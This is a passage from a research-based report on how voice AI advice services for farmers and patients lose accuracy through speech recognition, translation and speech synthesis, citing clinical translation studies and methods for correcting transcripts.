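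Taking audio directly can also lower scores. Qwen3-Omni, another direct-audio model, scored 0.666 with the spoken articles and 0.682 with the written ones, and did better with text for 23 of the 24 target languages.

### What a developer gives up

Direct-audio models cover fewer languages than cascades do. Omnilingual ASR handles more than 1,600 languages and NLLB about 200, so a developer can assemble some kind of cascade for most languages with a written form and a few million speakers. Qwen3-Omni officially supports only 10 of the 24 languages in *VoxSumm*, and the missing ones include Hindi, Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. Maltais and colleagues left Qwen3-Omni out of the Nigerian test because it does not support the languages tested. A developer working in those languages would have to rely on a few closed models, such as Gemini.

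For an advice service, losing the transcript may matter more. Developers use it to search farming manuals, run safety filters, correct known errors such as "Anna" for the contraceptive Antara, and find out why an answer went wrong. They could run a separate recogniser alongside the direct-audio model to keep a record, but its transcript might not match what the model acted on. In the music example, the log would have contained "rap" while the user heard rock.

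A developer also can't replace the recogniser in a direct-audio model when a better one for Odia or Gikuyu comes out. But direct-audio models may answer sooner. Choi and colleagues measured 0.88 seconds per request for the larger direct-audio model and 1.11 seconds for its cascade on the same hardware.

### Commercial products in 2026

On 2 December 2026, Google released two direct-audio models, Gemini 4 Live for conversation and Gemini 4 Live Translate for translation. Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, describe them as faster and more natural. The conversation model is available in the Gemini app and Search, and the translation model is coming to Google Translate and Meet (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*).

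Google has published more detail about the previous translation model. In its model card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)*, Google DeepMind (2026) places it in a series of "natively multimodal" models, meaning that one model handles both sound and text. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* adds that the model covers more than 70 languages, keeps the speaker's intonation and pitch, and starts translating before the speaker has finished. Intonation would be hard to keep if only text passed between the stages, but keeping it doesn't rule out an internal transcript of the kind Billa looked for.

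According to Google's developer documentation, Gemini 3.5 Live translate accepts only audio, returns translated speech with a text transcript, and cannot search documents or call other software. A farm advice service could use it to translate a caller's question but would still need another model to find and write the answer, so the service would again be a cascade.

Suppliers also still release separate parts for cascades. On 1 September 2026, Meta launched Muse Voice Transcribe, a live transcription model trained on more than 70 languages. Stasimioti (2026), in *Meta Launches Muse Voice Transcribe for Multilingual Transcription*, reports that Meta built it for uses including voice agents. The model also labels who is speaking, which could help a service whose callers often have a relative talking in the background.

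## What happens to the answer on its way back to the user?

Most services translate the language model's English answer and then convert it to speech. The model does not receive the translated version, so it cannot correct any changes these steps introduce.

### What can change in a correct answer

In farming and health advice, a single word or number can matter a great deal. These invented examples show how each part of an answer might change.

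| Part of the answer | The model's English answer | What the user might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and unit | Apply 50 kg per hectare | Apply 50 kg per acre |
| Condition | Do not spray unless you see larvae | Do not spray if you see larvae |
| Doubt | This may be leaf rust | This is leaf rust |
| Warning | Wear gloves, and keep children away for a day | Wear gloves |
| Refusal | I could not find this in the guidelines | The guidelines do not allow this |
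| Source | The county's 2019 maize guide recommends this | A guide recommends this |

A hectare is about 2.5 acres, so the farmer in the first row would apply about two and a half times the intended amount. The condition is easy to mistranslate because many languages have no single word for "unless" and use "if not" instead. If the translator drops the "not", it reverses the instruction.

Some real errors are just as serious. In *Google Translate Error Analysis for Mental Healthcare Information* (2024), Delfani, Temizöz and colleagues had native speakers of five languages check how the June 2023 version of Google Translate handled English mental health information. Out of 100 sentences from the UK's National Health Service website, nine had a critical error in Arabic, seven in Romanian, three in Persian, and none in Turkish or Spanish. In Persian, diet advice for people with depression changed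 from excluding alcohol to including it. Advice to practise yoga or meditation to avoid stress became advice to avoid yoga. The Arabic was fluent and grammatical, so a reader had no reason to doubt it.

Lists can also be mistranslated because English bullet points often leave out the subject. "Start to feel hopeless", for example, can be a symptom or an instruction. When Delfani and colleagues translated a leaflet on depression, the Persian and Turkish versions turned symptoms into commands, and one of the Persian commands was to kill yourself. Google has updated its translator since 2023, but language models still often answer in lists, and bullet points without subjects remain ambiguous.

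Refusals and source references also depend on exact wording. A user who hears that the guidelines do not allow something will probably stop asking, while one who hears that the service found nothing may call a midwife. A translated title may no longer match the manual's name, and a caller cannot look it up during the call anyway. The clinical tests described below provide little evidence about refusals or source references, because doctors' explanations and discharge instructions rarely contain them.

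### Negation mostly survives in simple sentences

Language models seem to translate the word "not" fairly reliably. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) had six small open models each translate 100 short English sentences, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight", into Vietnamese. Of the 600 translations, 596 kept the negation.

Translations from French and Vietnamese into English did almost as well. Between 89 and 97 of each model's 100 translations from Chinese kept the negation, but the true figure is probably higher because the software that checked them looked for words like "not". The researchers read a similar set of apparent failures and found that about 90% had expressed the negative another way, such as "unclear" for "not clear".

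These sentences, each with one clause and one plain "not", were much simpler than most advice. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 216 longer sentences, where the models did slightly worse on negative sentences than on positive ones, but they had left out words like "never" and any sentence in which it was unclear what the "not" applied to. The results are therefore a better guide to "Do not spray today" than to "Do not spray more than twice unless it rains". The 2023 test included an error of this harder kind. The leaflet said that people with depression can't eat and lose weight, but the Romanian translation said they cannot eat and cannot lose weight.

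### How "may" becomes "is"

Expressions of doubt are harder to measure, because people disagree about how confident a sentence sounds. *ACES* (2022) contains translations in which "might" was changed to "will" by hand to test whether automatic scores would detect the error, so it does not show how often translators make this mistake.

In *CONFI-Lingual*, Chechelnitsky, Ganesh Lakshmy and colleagues had GPT-4o translate English sentences with phrases like "I'm pretty certain it's" into one of 17 languages and back, 3,570 times in all. A scoring model, trained on how often people relied on answers with such phrases, then rated the confidence of the original and returned sentences. The rating stayed about the same in 74.6% of cases, rose in 15.2% and fell in 10.2%.

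There are three reasons to be careful with these figures. The researchers counted a change as significant if it exceeded one standard deviation of all the changes, a threshold some sentences will cross however small the changes are. The direction of the changes also needs confirming. The printed formula subtracts the returned sentence's score from the original's, so a rise in confidence should be negative, but the paper treats positive values as rises. Finally, an answer goes through only one translation on its way to a user, while the test sentences were also translated back into English, which may have caused some of the changes.

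Chechelnitsky and colleagues found no significant link between changes in confidence and a quality estimation score in the six languages they checked. A service that screens its translations with such a score probably won't catch a missing "may".

Doubt can also disappear before translation starts, when a model rewords an answer to make it shorter or friendlier. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models rewrite English sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original, and its judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did. The models changed the certainty of radiology sentences in 24% to 38% of cases when paraphrasing them, and in 13% to 27% when simplifying them for patients. Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5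 to 2 times as often as they weakened them.

Repeated rewriting can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty removed most of the bias towards overconfidence, but about 40% of the rewritten scientific findings still became either more certain or less certain. Belem and colleagues did not test translation, but their results matter for designs like Digital Green's two-step one, which adds another rewording before translation.

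### Reading the answer aloud

Before a synthesiser can produce sound, software has to turn numbers, symbols and abbreviations into words. It should read "2–3 ml/l" as "two to three millilitres per litre", and a farmer who hears "twenty-three" instead will use about ten times too much. The correct words can also depend on the country, since "1.500" normally means one thousand five hundred in Indonesia but one and a half in Britain.

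Spelling can also leave the pronunciation ambiguous. Yoruba uses tone to distinguish words, but people often write it without tone marks. The words for husband, hoe and vehicle then look the same, and the synthesiser has to choose a pronunciation from context. A reader could also use context to identify the word, but a listener hears only the pronunciation the synthesiser chose.

The hospital study *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested FarmerChat) gives some idea of how much the voice itself matters. It compared certified medical interpreters with LingualAI, a UTHealth Houston app that recognises speech, translates it and speaks the translation. Actors performed three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations, 33 lines in all, in English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated recordings of the app's and the interpreters' translations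 from 1 to 5, without being told which was which.

| Quality | Interpreters | LingualAI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 4.81 | 4.75 |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Pacing | 4.88 | 4.46 |
| Rhythm and intonation | 4.89 | 4.30 |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 |
| Confidence in clinical use | 4.82 | 4.22 |

The researchers decided in advance to treat the app as no worse than the interpreters if they could rule out a gap of 0.30 points or more. The app passed on terms, meaning and completeness and failed on everything else in the table. With a stricter limit of 0.20, it passed only on terms. The raters often disagreed with one another, and some may have recognised the synthetic voice and marked the app down.

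Most of the remaining errors were in delivery, such as pauses in the wrong place or flat intonation. Clinicians who understood both languages rated how the speech sounded, but the LingualAI study did not test whether a patient could repeat an instruction correctly after hearing it once. The lower score for clarity suggests this is worth testing, especially over a phone line.

### How machines compare with professional interpreters and translators

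The LingualAI ratings do not show how often dangerous errors occur. The best recent test of this in spoken translation is *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026). It used 14 recorded passages of doctors talking to patients, averaging 78.5 words and including "um" and "ah". A researcher read each passage aloud to the Google Translate app once for each of six languages, while an interpreter for each language worked from the original recordings.

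Other professionals translated everything back into English, and two researchers looked for differences from the original. A clinician with 25 years' experience then judged which differences could affect care, without knowing which language had been used or whether a person or the app had translated the passage. The clinician found such errors in 28 of the app's 84 translations (33.3%) and 4 of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%).

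Feinberg and colleagues give examples of these errors without saying whether the app or an interpreter made them. One doctor told a patient to do something "every morning even if you don't have a headache". The translation read "If you don't have a headache every morning", which reverses the condition. In another example, an explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, became something about "self-prevention".

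Written translation is closer to what happens to a chatbot's answer, because the answer is also translated from text. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's Azure translator with professional translators on 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. The sections came from 34 sets of instructions that a children's hospital in Seattle had given to families. Other professional translators graded the results without knowing who had produced them, and paediatricians decided the cases where the graders were unsure. The table shows the share of passages in each study with an error that could affect care.

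| Language | Spoken, Google Translate | Spoken, interpreters | Written, Azure | Written, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 14% | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 14% | 7% | 41% | 14% |
| Amharic | 29% | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| Arabic | 36% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Swahili | 50% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Burmese | 57% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Chinese | not tested | not tested | 52% | 20% |
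| Somali | not tested | not tested | 92% | 13% |

In both studies, the machines did well in Spanish and badly in languages with less training text. The individual figures are less certain. The spoken figures for each language come from only 14 passages, and one clinician judged all of them. Feinberg's team also used the same passages in every language, so the 84 translations are not independent. Its interpreters' results may reflect the individuals as much as the profession, since the one Amharic interpreter made three of the four serious human errors. Differences in grading probably explain part of the gap between 14% and 41% for Vietnamese, since Martos and colleagues counted any error that could delay care.

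Two of the errors that the graders considered harmful to patients occurred in translations of clear English sentences. One left out an instruction to take rescue medicine when a child feels unwell. The other changed a feeding tube to a "test tube" in a sentence about checking that it was in the right place. The paper does not identify which translations contained these errors.

General language models may translate better than older systems. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the three systems on 20 heart and lung consultations recorded at a hospital in Taiwan. The researchers typed transcripts into ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Google Translate, and an assistant read them aloud to UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app. Eight medical interpreters scored the accuracy of 40 exchanges from 0 to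 5. The median score was 5 for ChatGPT and 2 for each of the other two systems. In one exchange, Google Translate and UD Talk mistranslated a patient's kidney test result as "index finger".

ChatGPT had some advantages in this comparison. Its prompt identified each speaker and the type of clinic, and the researchers left out exchanges where all three translations were identical, which made the differences look larger. Testing Google Translate and UD Talk was nearly the same as testing one system twice, because UD Talk relies mainly on Google's technology and 87% of their translations were identical. Fourteen Japanese speakers also rated their satisfaction with 25 of the exchanges. The paper's text says they preferred ChatGPT, but UD Talk has the top scores in the results table, so the interpreters' ratings are the safer evidence. Chao and colleagues did not count clinically significant errors.

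Other tests of language models mostly agree for widely spoken languages. In Carreras Tartak (2026), Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 emergency discharge instructions accurate. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese, but fewer in Russian. At 90% accuracy, if errors were independent, about a third of four-sentence answers would contain at least one inaccurate sentence, though not necessarily a harmful one.

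None of these comparisons counted dose errors separately. The closest evidence is a 2021 test by Cornelison and colleagues, summarised by Chao and colleagues, of how well Google Translate handled the directions and advice for 100 common medicines. The translations were accurate 77% of the time in Chinese, 54% in Arabic and 38% in Spanish, and 29% of the errors were clinically significant or potentially life-threatening. Those results are old and combine doses with other advice.

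### What carries over to a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer reaches the translator as clean text, whereas Google Translate's voice mode in the clinic first had to recognise spontaneous English, with its hesitations and half-finished sentences. The rate of serious errors should therefore be lower than 33% with the same translator and languages. The written study is a better guide to chatbot answers, and its results were still poor in three of the four languages.

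The choice of translator probably matters most. In Tencent's comparison, Microsoft Translator did far worse than the best general models on languages with less training text. A service that answers in Somali or Swahili through an ordinary cloud translator is likely to make many serious errors. One that uses a current frontier model would probably do much better, but none of these clinical studies tested such a model in those languages. ASHABot's developers switched from Azure to GPT-4 to make their Hindi answers easier to understand.

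Part of ChatGPT's lead in Taiwan may carry over only if developers give the translator more context. ChatGPT had the context that it was translating a conversation in a heart or lung clinic. In most cascades, the outbound translator receives only the English answer, but Mazumder and colleagues found that this final step usually did better when it also had the user's original question.

Someone calling a farm advice line at night has no interpreter available, so the comparison with human interpreters is less relevant to them than how often the translation is wrong and whether errors can be corrected. A doctor can see that a patient looks puzzled and explain again, but even then people misjudge how well they have understood each other. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on translation apps in which health professionals said they had achieved their goals in over 80% of consultations but were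 satisfied with the communication in only 54%. A caller hears the answer once, in a confident voice, and the software receives no sign of confusion unless the caller speaks up.

Hospitals can also have a person check a translation before a patient receives it. Martos and colleagues explain that in the United States, the Affordable Care Act requires human review of machine-translated medical documents when accuracy is essential. There is no time for this review when an assistant has to reply within seconds.

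### Why a short answer can hide a mistake

Suppose a farmer in Bihar asks in Hindi how much fertiliser to put on sorghum (*jvār*), and the speech recogniser transcribes the word as barley (*jau*). In this invented example, sorghum needs 20 kilograms per acre and barley needs 50. The model looks up the correct amount for barley and, because the developer asked for short answers, writes "Apply 50 kilograms per acre." Translation and speech synthesis add no errors, so the farmer hears the amount for barley with no mention of the crop.

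The farmer can't tell from that sentence that the system misheard the crop. The amount is plausible, the Hindi is good, and the answer seems to fit the question. Someone who asks about mushrooms and hears about mosquitoes will notice at once, but a dose alone doesn't show which crop it is for. Short answers like "yes", "twice a week" or "wait until after the rain" also don't show which question the system answered.

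An answer that began "For barley" would give the farmer a chance to object, although on a bad line the farmer may confuse *jau* and *jvār* just as the recogniser did. An app could also show the transcript on screen, but a plain phone call could not.

### Three failures that sound the same

The farmer could also hear "Apply 50 kilograms per acre" for two different reasons. With the same invented figures, the right amount for sorghum is 20 kilograms per acre, or about 50 kilograms per hectare.

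| Failure | Question the model received | The model's English answer | What the farmer hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, badly translated | How much fertiliser for sorghum? | Apply 50 kg per hectare | Apply 50 kg per acre |
| Right answer to the wrong question | How much fertiliser for barley? | Apply 50 kg per acre | Apply 50 kg per acre |
| Wrong answer, well translated | How much fertiliser for sorghum? | Apply 50 kg per acre | Apply 50 kg per acre |

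The farmer applies two and a half times too much in all three cases. If the farmer complained that the dose was wrong, the developer could not tell which case it was, and each has a different repair. A bad translation needs a better translator or a rule about units, a misheard crop needs a better recogniser, and a wrong answer needs a better model or better documents.

Different people would also find each of these errors. An agronomist who reads the English questions and answers would catch the wrong answer but approve the other two, because each English answer is correct for the English question. Someone who reads both English and Hindi could spot the bad translation by comparing the two versions of the answer. To find the misheard crop, somebody has to check the transcript against the recording. A service that tests its answers with an LLM judge that grades only the English text will,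 like the agronomist, score both the mistranslated dose and the barley dose as correct.

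## Which repairs inside the system have been shown to work?

The repairs with the best evidence are removing other people's voices from the recording and correcting names against a list of known terms. Most of that evidence is about transcripts, and some is about translations. Few tests of repairs for speech recognition errors measured the effect on the final answer, and those that did found small gains or none.

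### Cleaning the recording and isolating the farmer

Digital Green's 2026 pipeline for FarmerChat adds processing steps around a speech recogniser without changing the recogniser itself. Singh and colleagues added the steps one at a time, using the same four recognisers and farmers' recordings as in their comparison of single-speaker and multi-speaker clips.

The pipeline first cleans noisy clips with a small program that reduces the noise by at most 6 dB, because stronger cleaning also removes sounds the recogniser needs. On the noisiest clips, this lowered Gemini's word error rate by 14.7 percentage points and IndicConformer's by 1.0, but raised Azure's by 3.4 and Sarvam's by 6.1, so cleaning needs testing with the recogniser the service uses. Even with Gemini, 28 clips improved, 20 got worse and 46 stayed the same, so a few large improvements produced the gain. Cleaning takes about a tenth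 of a second when it runs. The test used the dataset's labels to identify noisy clips, and the pipeline's own noise check may choose less well.

Next, the pipeline works out who spoke when. It ignores anyone who speaks only briefly and keeps the loudest of the others, assuming that the farmer holds the phone. When a helper holds it, as in the recording about mustard pests, the rule could keep the wrong voice.

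The table shows word error rates before and after the whole pipeline.

| Recogniser | All clips | Clips with several speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.9% → 33.9% | 82.5% → 48.0% |
| Sarvam | 39.9% → 32.2% | 71.3% → 46.4% |
| Azure | 43.9% → 36.9% | 68.6% → 46.5% |
| IndicConformer | 36.5% → 34.7% | 50.8% → 42.9% |

The three cloud recognisers' error rates fell by 16% to 23% in relative terms, and by 32% to 42% when several people were talking. Nearly all of this improvement came from isolating the farmer's voice. The recognisers still made about one error for every three words spoken.

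Much of the gain probably comes from removing bystanders' words rather than recovering more of the farmer's. Singh and colleagues also calculated a score that rises when a transcript contains more of the farmer's words and falls when it contains other words. For Gemini, this score rose only from 62% to 66% on clips with several speakers. If the language model could already find the farmer's question in the longer transcript, the answers may have improved less than the error rates suggest.

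Isolating a voice can also cut off the farmer's first or last words. On 90 pilot clips with only one speaker, the same score fell from 71% to 67%. Digital Green therefore runs this step only when software detects a second person speaking for at least a second. In a pilot, that check matched human annotations 76% of the time. Digital Green also retrained the program that separates speakers, because none of the nine systems it tested worked well on this audio. The retrained program costs about two US cents per hour of audio to run.

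Filtering out stretches without speech prevents most invented text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared several ways to stop Whisper from transcribing sounds that aren't speech, such as a rooster, which it once transcribed as "i'm the best". On the three sets of non-speech recordings described earlier, Whisper large-v3 wrote text for an average of 47% of clips. Deleting known stock phrases from its output lowered this only to 44%, while a separate speech detector, of the kind many services already run, lowered it to 5%.

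Their own method changes Whisper's internal numbers while it runs, to make it more likely to label audio as containing no speech. This lowered the rate to 4%, but Whisper then rejected 1.4% to 2.9% of audiobook clips that contained speech. The speech detector rejected none, so it looks like the better choice for most services. Audiobooks are much clearer than phone calls, though, so the detector may miss more of what callers say.

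### Correcting farming words from a list

After speech recognition, Digital Green's pipeline corrects farming words using a list of about 18,000 terms taken from roughly 100,000 Hindi questions. It checks only words that almost never appear in those questions, and replaces a word only if one listed term is clearly the closest in sound. In a question about wheat, for example, it changed *kharpatvā*, which is not a word, to *kharpatvār* (weed).

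Because of these strict rules, the list changed only 194 transcripts, or fewer than 2%, when Singh and colleagues ran it on each of the four recognisers' transcripts of 2,677 clips. The error rate fell in 37 of the changed transcripts, rose in 17 and stayed the same in 140, usually because the new word was wrong too. Fourteen of the 17 harmful changes were to Gemini's transcripts, where an unfamiliar word was more often a real but rare one.

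The list cannot correct the most common confusions, such as *dāvā* (claim) for *davā* (medicine or pesticide), because the software does not change ordinary words. Only the rest of the sentence can show which word the farmer meant, and no step in the pipeline uses that context.

Digital Green has designed a final check for questions in which a crop, chemical or dose is in doubt, but has not yet measured how well it works. The check would send the question and a list of the doubtful words to a stronger language model, which could then ask the farmer about them or give a more cautious answer.

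### Passing on more than one transcript

Developers can give later stages more than the recogniser's top transcript. An N-best list contains several complete transcripts, such as the five most probable. Another format shows the options at each uncertain point, as in "How do I grow mosquitoes|mushrooms on straw?" A confidence score marks a doubtful word but includes no alternative.

Suppose a farmer asks how to grow mushrooms on straw, and the correct transcript is the recogniser's second choice. The numbers below are invented.

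| Transcript | Recogniser's probability | Chance that a caller asks this | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I grow mosquitoes on straw? | 0.6 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000006 |
| How do I grow mushrooms on straw? | 0.3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 |

If a service passes on only the top transcript, the question is about mosquitoes. Taking both columns into account makes mushrooms 50 times as likely. A translation model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it tends to produce sentences that make sense, which can have a similar effect. The list would help less with the question about the shed, which makes sense with either word.

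Min and colleagues tested this approach on translation from English to Chinese. The top transcript contained 92.0% of the words in the correct one, and the top 20 together contained 95.5%. In one case the top transcript had "distributed lecture", and the correct "distributed ledger" appeared further down the list. When they translated each of the top five separately, the first gave the best translation only 45% of the time. Choosing the best of the five translations each time raised the BLEU score from 32.9 to 36.0, but a real service would not know which one was best.

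The gain was much smaller when the translation model had to combine the candidates itself. A standard cascade scored 36.8, and adding the five candidates raised this to 36.9. Min and colleagues then lined up the matching words across the candidates and trained the model for about an hour, which raised the score to 37.3. Correct text scored 40.2, so the method recovered about a seventh of the loss. About one word in 22 was missing from all 20 transcripts, so choosing among them could not restore it.

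### Letting a language model rewrite the transcript

A language model can also rewrite a single transcript, but it may change words that were right, as GPT-4o mini did with clear read speech. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which corrected its own transcripts and those of a separate recogniser, with and without the audio. The table shows how many error-free transcripts had at least one error afterwards.

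| Recordings | Own transcript, text only | Own transcript, with audio | Other recogniser, text only | Other recogniser, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Without the audio, Gemini damaged up to a third of the correct transcripts, despite instructions to change only likely errors. Some of the changes affected only spelling, but others changed the meaning. Gemini turned a correct "loss of hair" into "loss of hearing" and changed "oxyconosol", a misspelling of the antifungal drug oxiconazole, to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. With the audio, it wrote "oxiconazole" and corrected "see you soon" to "seizure".

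The average error rate did not reflect this damage. When Gemini corrected another recogniser's medical transcripts without audio, the word error rate stayed at about 16%, because Gemini added about as many errors as it fixed. With audio, the rate fell by 1.5 points. The two versions also used different instructions, so the audio may not explain the whole difference. The open model Voxtral rarely changed anything when it had only text, and giving it audio did not consistently reduce the damage it did.

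Sending the audio means paying for a second model that can process sound, which weakens the case for a separate recogniser. A cheaper safeguard is to limit what the corrector may change. *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (2024) proposes letting it correct only sentences with low overall confidence, only sentences that contain a low-confidence word, or only the low-confidence words themselves. These limits would miss errors made with high confidence, and Whisper is often highly confident when it invents text. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) describes a system that looks for errors before correcting them and checks each correction afterwards.

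A model can also correct the transcript and its translation together. In *Speech Translation Refinement using Large Language Models*, Dou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that this gave better translations than correcting the translation alone.

### Supplying names and terms

Correction is safer when the model may insert only terms from an approved list. In *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026), Whisper large-v3 transcribed each recording five times with different amounts of randomness. Software then picked up to 200 listed terms that resembled words in the transcripts. GPT-4o chose the best transcript and could replace a word or phrase only with one of those terms. A rule blocked replacements spelled very differently from the original words, and another call to a language model reviewed the rest.

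The table gives the word error rate on the listed terms alone.

| Recordings | No correction | List and one transcript | List and five transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | 15.9% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Air traffic control | 42.0% | 37.4% | 34.6% |
| Medical speech | 15.6% | 12.1% | 11.9% |
| Common Voice (general English) | 17.9% | 12.4% | 9.2% |
| Dialogues with film titles | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

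The list accounted for most of the improvement on earnings calls and medical speech. Extra transcripts helped more on air traffic control recordings, where the audio was very noisy and a single transcript often lacked the term. The overall word error rate hardly changed on earnings calls and fell from 13.0% to 9.8% on medical speech.

The Common Voice result is probably too optimistic. Common Voice has no list of terms, so Kumar and Sachdeva used software to extract one, apparently from the test material itself. A real service would have to guess in advance which names callers will use. The method also needs five passes through the recogniser and extra model calls for each recording, which could make it too slow for a phone service. It reduced errors on listed terms by 13% to 49% in relative terms with GPT-4o, and by 2% to 28% with the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

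A list can also add words to a transcript that nobody said. In transcripts of earnings calls, the share of names that were correct fell from 92.7% to 89.8%. *LOGIC* (2026) gives this as a reason not to let a model rewrite whole transcripts. Its method instead makes listed names more probable while the recogniser transcribes, which requires access to the recogniser's internals. Most cloud services don't give developers that access.

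Translation models can also use word lists. *WARDEN* (2026) covers Wardaman, an endangered Australian language with only six hours of training recordings. Its software finds dictionary words that resemble those in the transcript and gives the translation model their English meanings, along with a score for how closely each word matched. The model can then use a word's meaning even if the recogniser misspelled it.

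### Training the translator on faulty transcripts

Translation software learns mostly from clean text, so developers can prepare it for speech by adding recognition errors to its training data. Bertin-Lemée, Klein and colleagues did this for French to English in *Robust Translation of French Live Speech Transcripts* (2022). They removed punctuation and capital letters, repeated or dropped words, and replaced words with others that sound alike. They also split numbers as the recogniser did, so "2001" became "2 1000 1".

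The BLEU score rose from 28.6 to 35.2 on European Parliament speeches and from 23.2 to 32.9 on TEDx talks. A separate model that cleaned up the transcript before translation raised the scores only to 32.7 and 29.5. Much of the gain may come from handling missing punctuation, because the original translator had not been trained on unpunctuated text. The gain should be smaller for a service whose recogniser already adds punctuation.

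The kind of error used in training also matters. In *PiDA*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Vietnamese-to-English translator on 3,000 clean sentences and 3,000 copies in which software had replaced some syllables with similar-sounding ones. On transcripts from the better of two recognisers, the translator's BLEU score was 28.3, compared with 27.5 when the syllables were replaced at random and 26.3 after training on clean sentences alone. In one test sentence, the recogniser wrote *ích* (useful) instead of *ít* (little). The translator trained only on clean text wrote "usefully or without effect", while the one trained on sound-alike errors correctly wrote "little or no effect".

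Training only on real faulty transcripts worked about as well on speech but lowered the score on clean text by one point. Mixing in clean sentences avoided this loss. The method needs no recordings, so it is attractive for languages with more text than audio. But even the best version scored more than five points lower on transcripts than on correct text.

Developers who cannot train a translator can choose one by testing candidates on real transcripts. *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (2025) reports that one model translated correct text better than another but lost much of its quality on recognised speech, so the team chose the other. The transcripts with the lowest word error rate did not give the best translations, possibly because their punctuation and capitalisation were inconsistent.

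The translator can also use the audio itself. In *End-to-End Speech Translation Guided by Robust Translation Capability of Large Language Model* (2025), Higuchi, Ogawa and Kobayashi had a language model translate German transcripts into English and trained a small additional component to write the final version. The system scored 30.9 BLEU with access to the audio and 28.6 without it, while an ordinary cascade scored 29.7. The component works only with the language model it was trained with, so changing that model requires retraining the component.

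### Do the answers get better?

In a small pilot at Digital Green, Singh and colleagues tested whether noise cleaning changed the advice that farmers receive. They ran transcripts made with and without cleaning through the whole advisory system, and a language model compared the answers without being told which transcript each came from. Better transcripts of the noisy clips did not change which answers the model preferred. On the hardest clips, both transcripts were wrong in different ways. The pilot did not test isolating the farmer's voice, so how that step affects the answers is still unknown.

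The two prompt changes described earlier also made little difference to answers. Jung and Choi warned the model about transcription errors, and ASHABot paired the Hindi question with its translation.

Giving a language model the speech recogniser's alternative words improved its answers slightly. Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, tested this at Amazon on 4,800 English questions in synthetic speech, each with a passage that contained the answer. The recogniser's word error rate was 19%. They gave GPT-3.5 either the top transcript or a version that also showed any other word with a probability of at least 30%. It gave exactly the right answer to 43.0% of the questions with the top transcript, 44.7% with the alternatives and 47.9% with correct text, so the alternatives recovered about a third of the accuracy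 lost to recognition errors.

In one question, the recogniser wrote "one was his article published" instead of "when". GPT-3.5 answered with the article's title, but when it received both candidate words, as "one|when", it gave the right year. The alternatives could also cause wrong answers. The recogniser had transcribed "what do these teachers not do?" correctly, but the version with alternatives had "knocked|knock" in place of "not", and GPT-3.5 answered "knock". On very noisy recordings, where more than about 70% of the words were wrong, the top transcript alone worked better.

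The gain also depended on the prompt and the model. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored lower with the alternatives (35.3%) than without them (36.5%). The much smaller BLOOMZ-3B did worse with them even when it had an example, falling from 27.1% to 24.3%. Current large models would probably use the alternatives better than GPT-3.5 did, but adding them could worsen the answers of a service that runs a small model to save money.

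## How can a user or an operator notice an error?

Callers are in the best position to notice that the system misunderstood the question, because they know what they asked and the operator of the service was not there when they spoke. Operators are better placed to notice a bad answer, because they can look up the transcript, both translations and the answer, while callers usually don't know what the right answer is.

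### What a caller can check

Most callers cannot read the English question or the English answer, so a check has to put some of that hidden text into a form they can judge.

| Check | What the caller gets | Errors it can reveal | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript on screen | The question as the recogniser wrote it | Misheard and missing words | Any translation error |
| Transcript read aloud | The same text as speech | The same, except words that sound alike | Any translation error |
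| Question restated in the answer | "For barley, apply 50 kilograms per acre" | Misheard or mistranslated key words | Errors in the advice itself |
| Back-translation of the question | The English question, translated into the caller's language | Many recognition and translation errors | Errors that the return trip undoes |
| Quality estimation warning | A notice that a translation may be poor | Translations that score badly | Misheard words and fluent mistakes |

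The system can read the transcript aloud, which helps people who do not read and works on a plain phone line. But recognisers tend to confuse words that sound alike, and these errors are the hardest to hear. The Hindi *davā* (medicine or pesticide) and *dāvā* (claim), for example, differ mainly in the length of one vowel, which a hurried caller on a bad line could easily miss.

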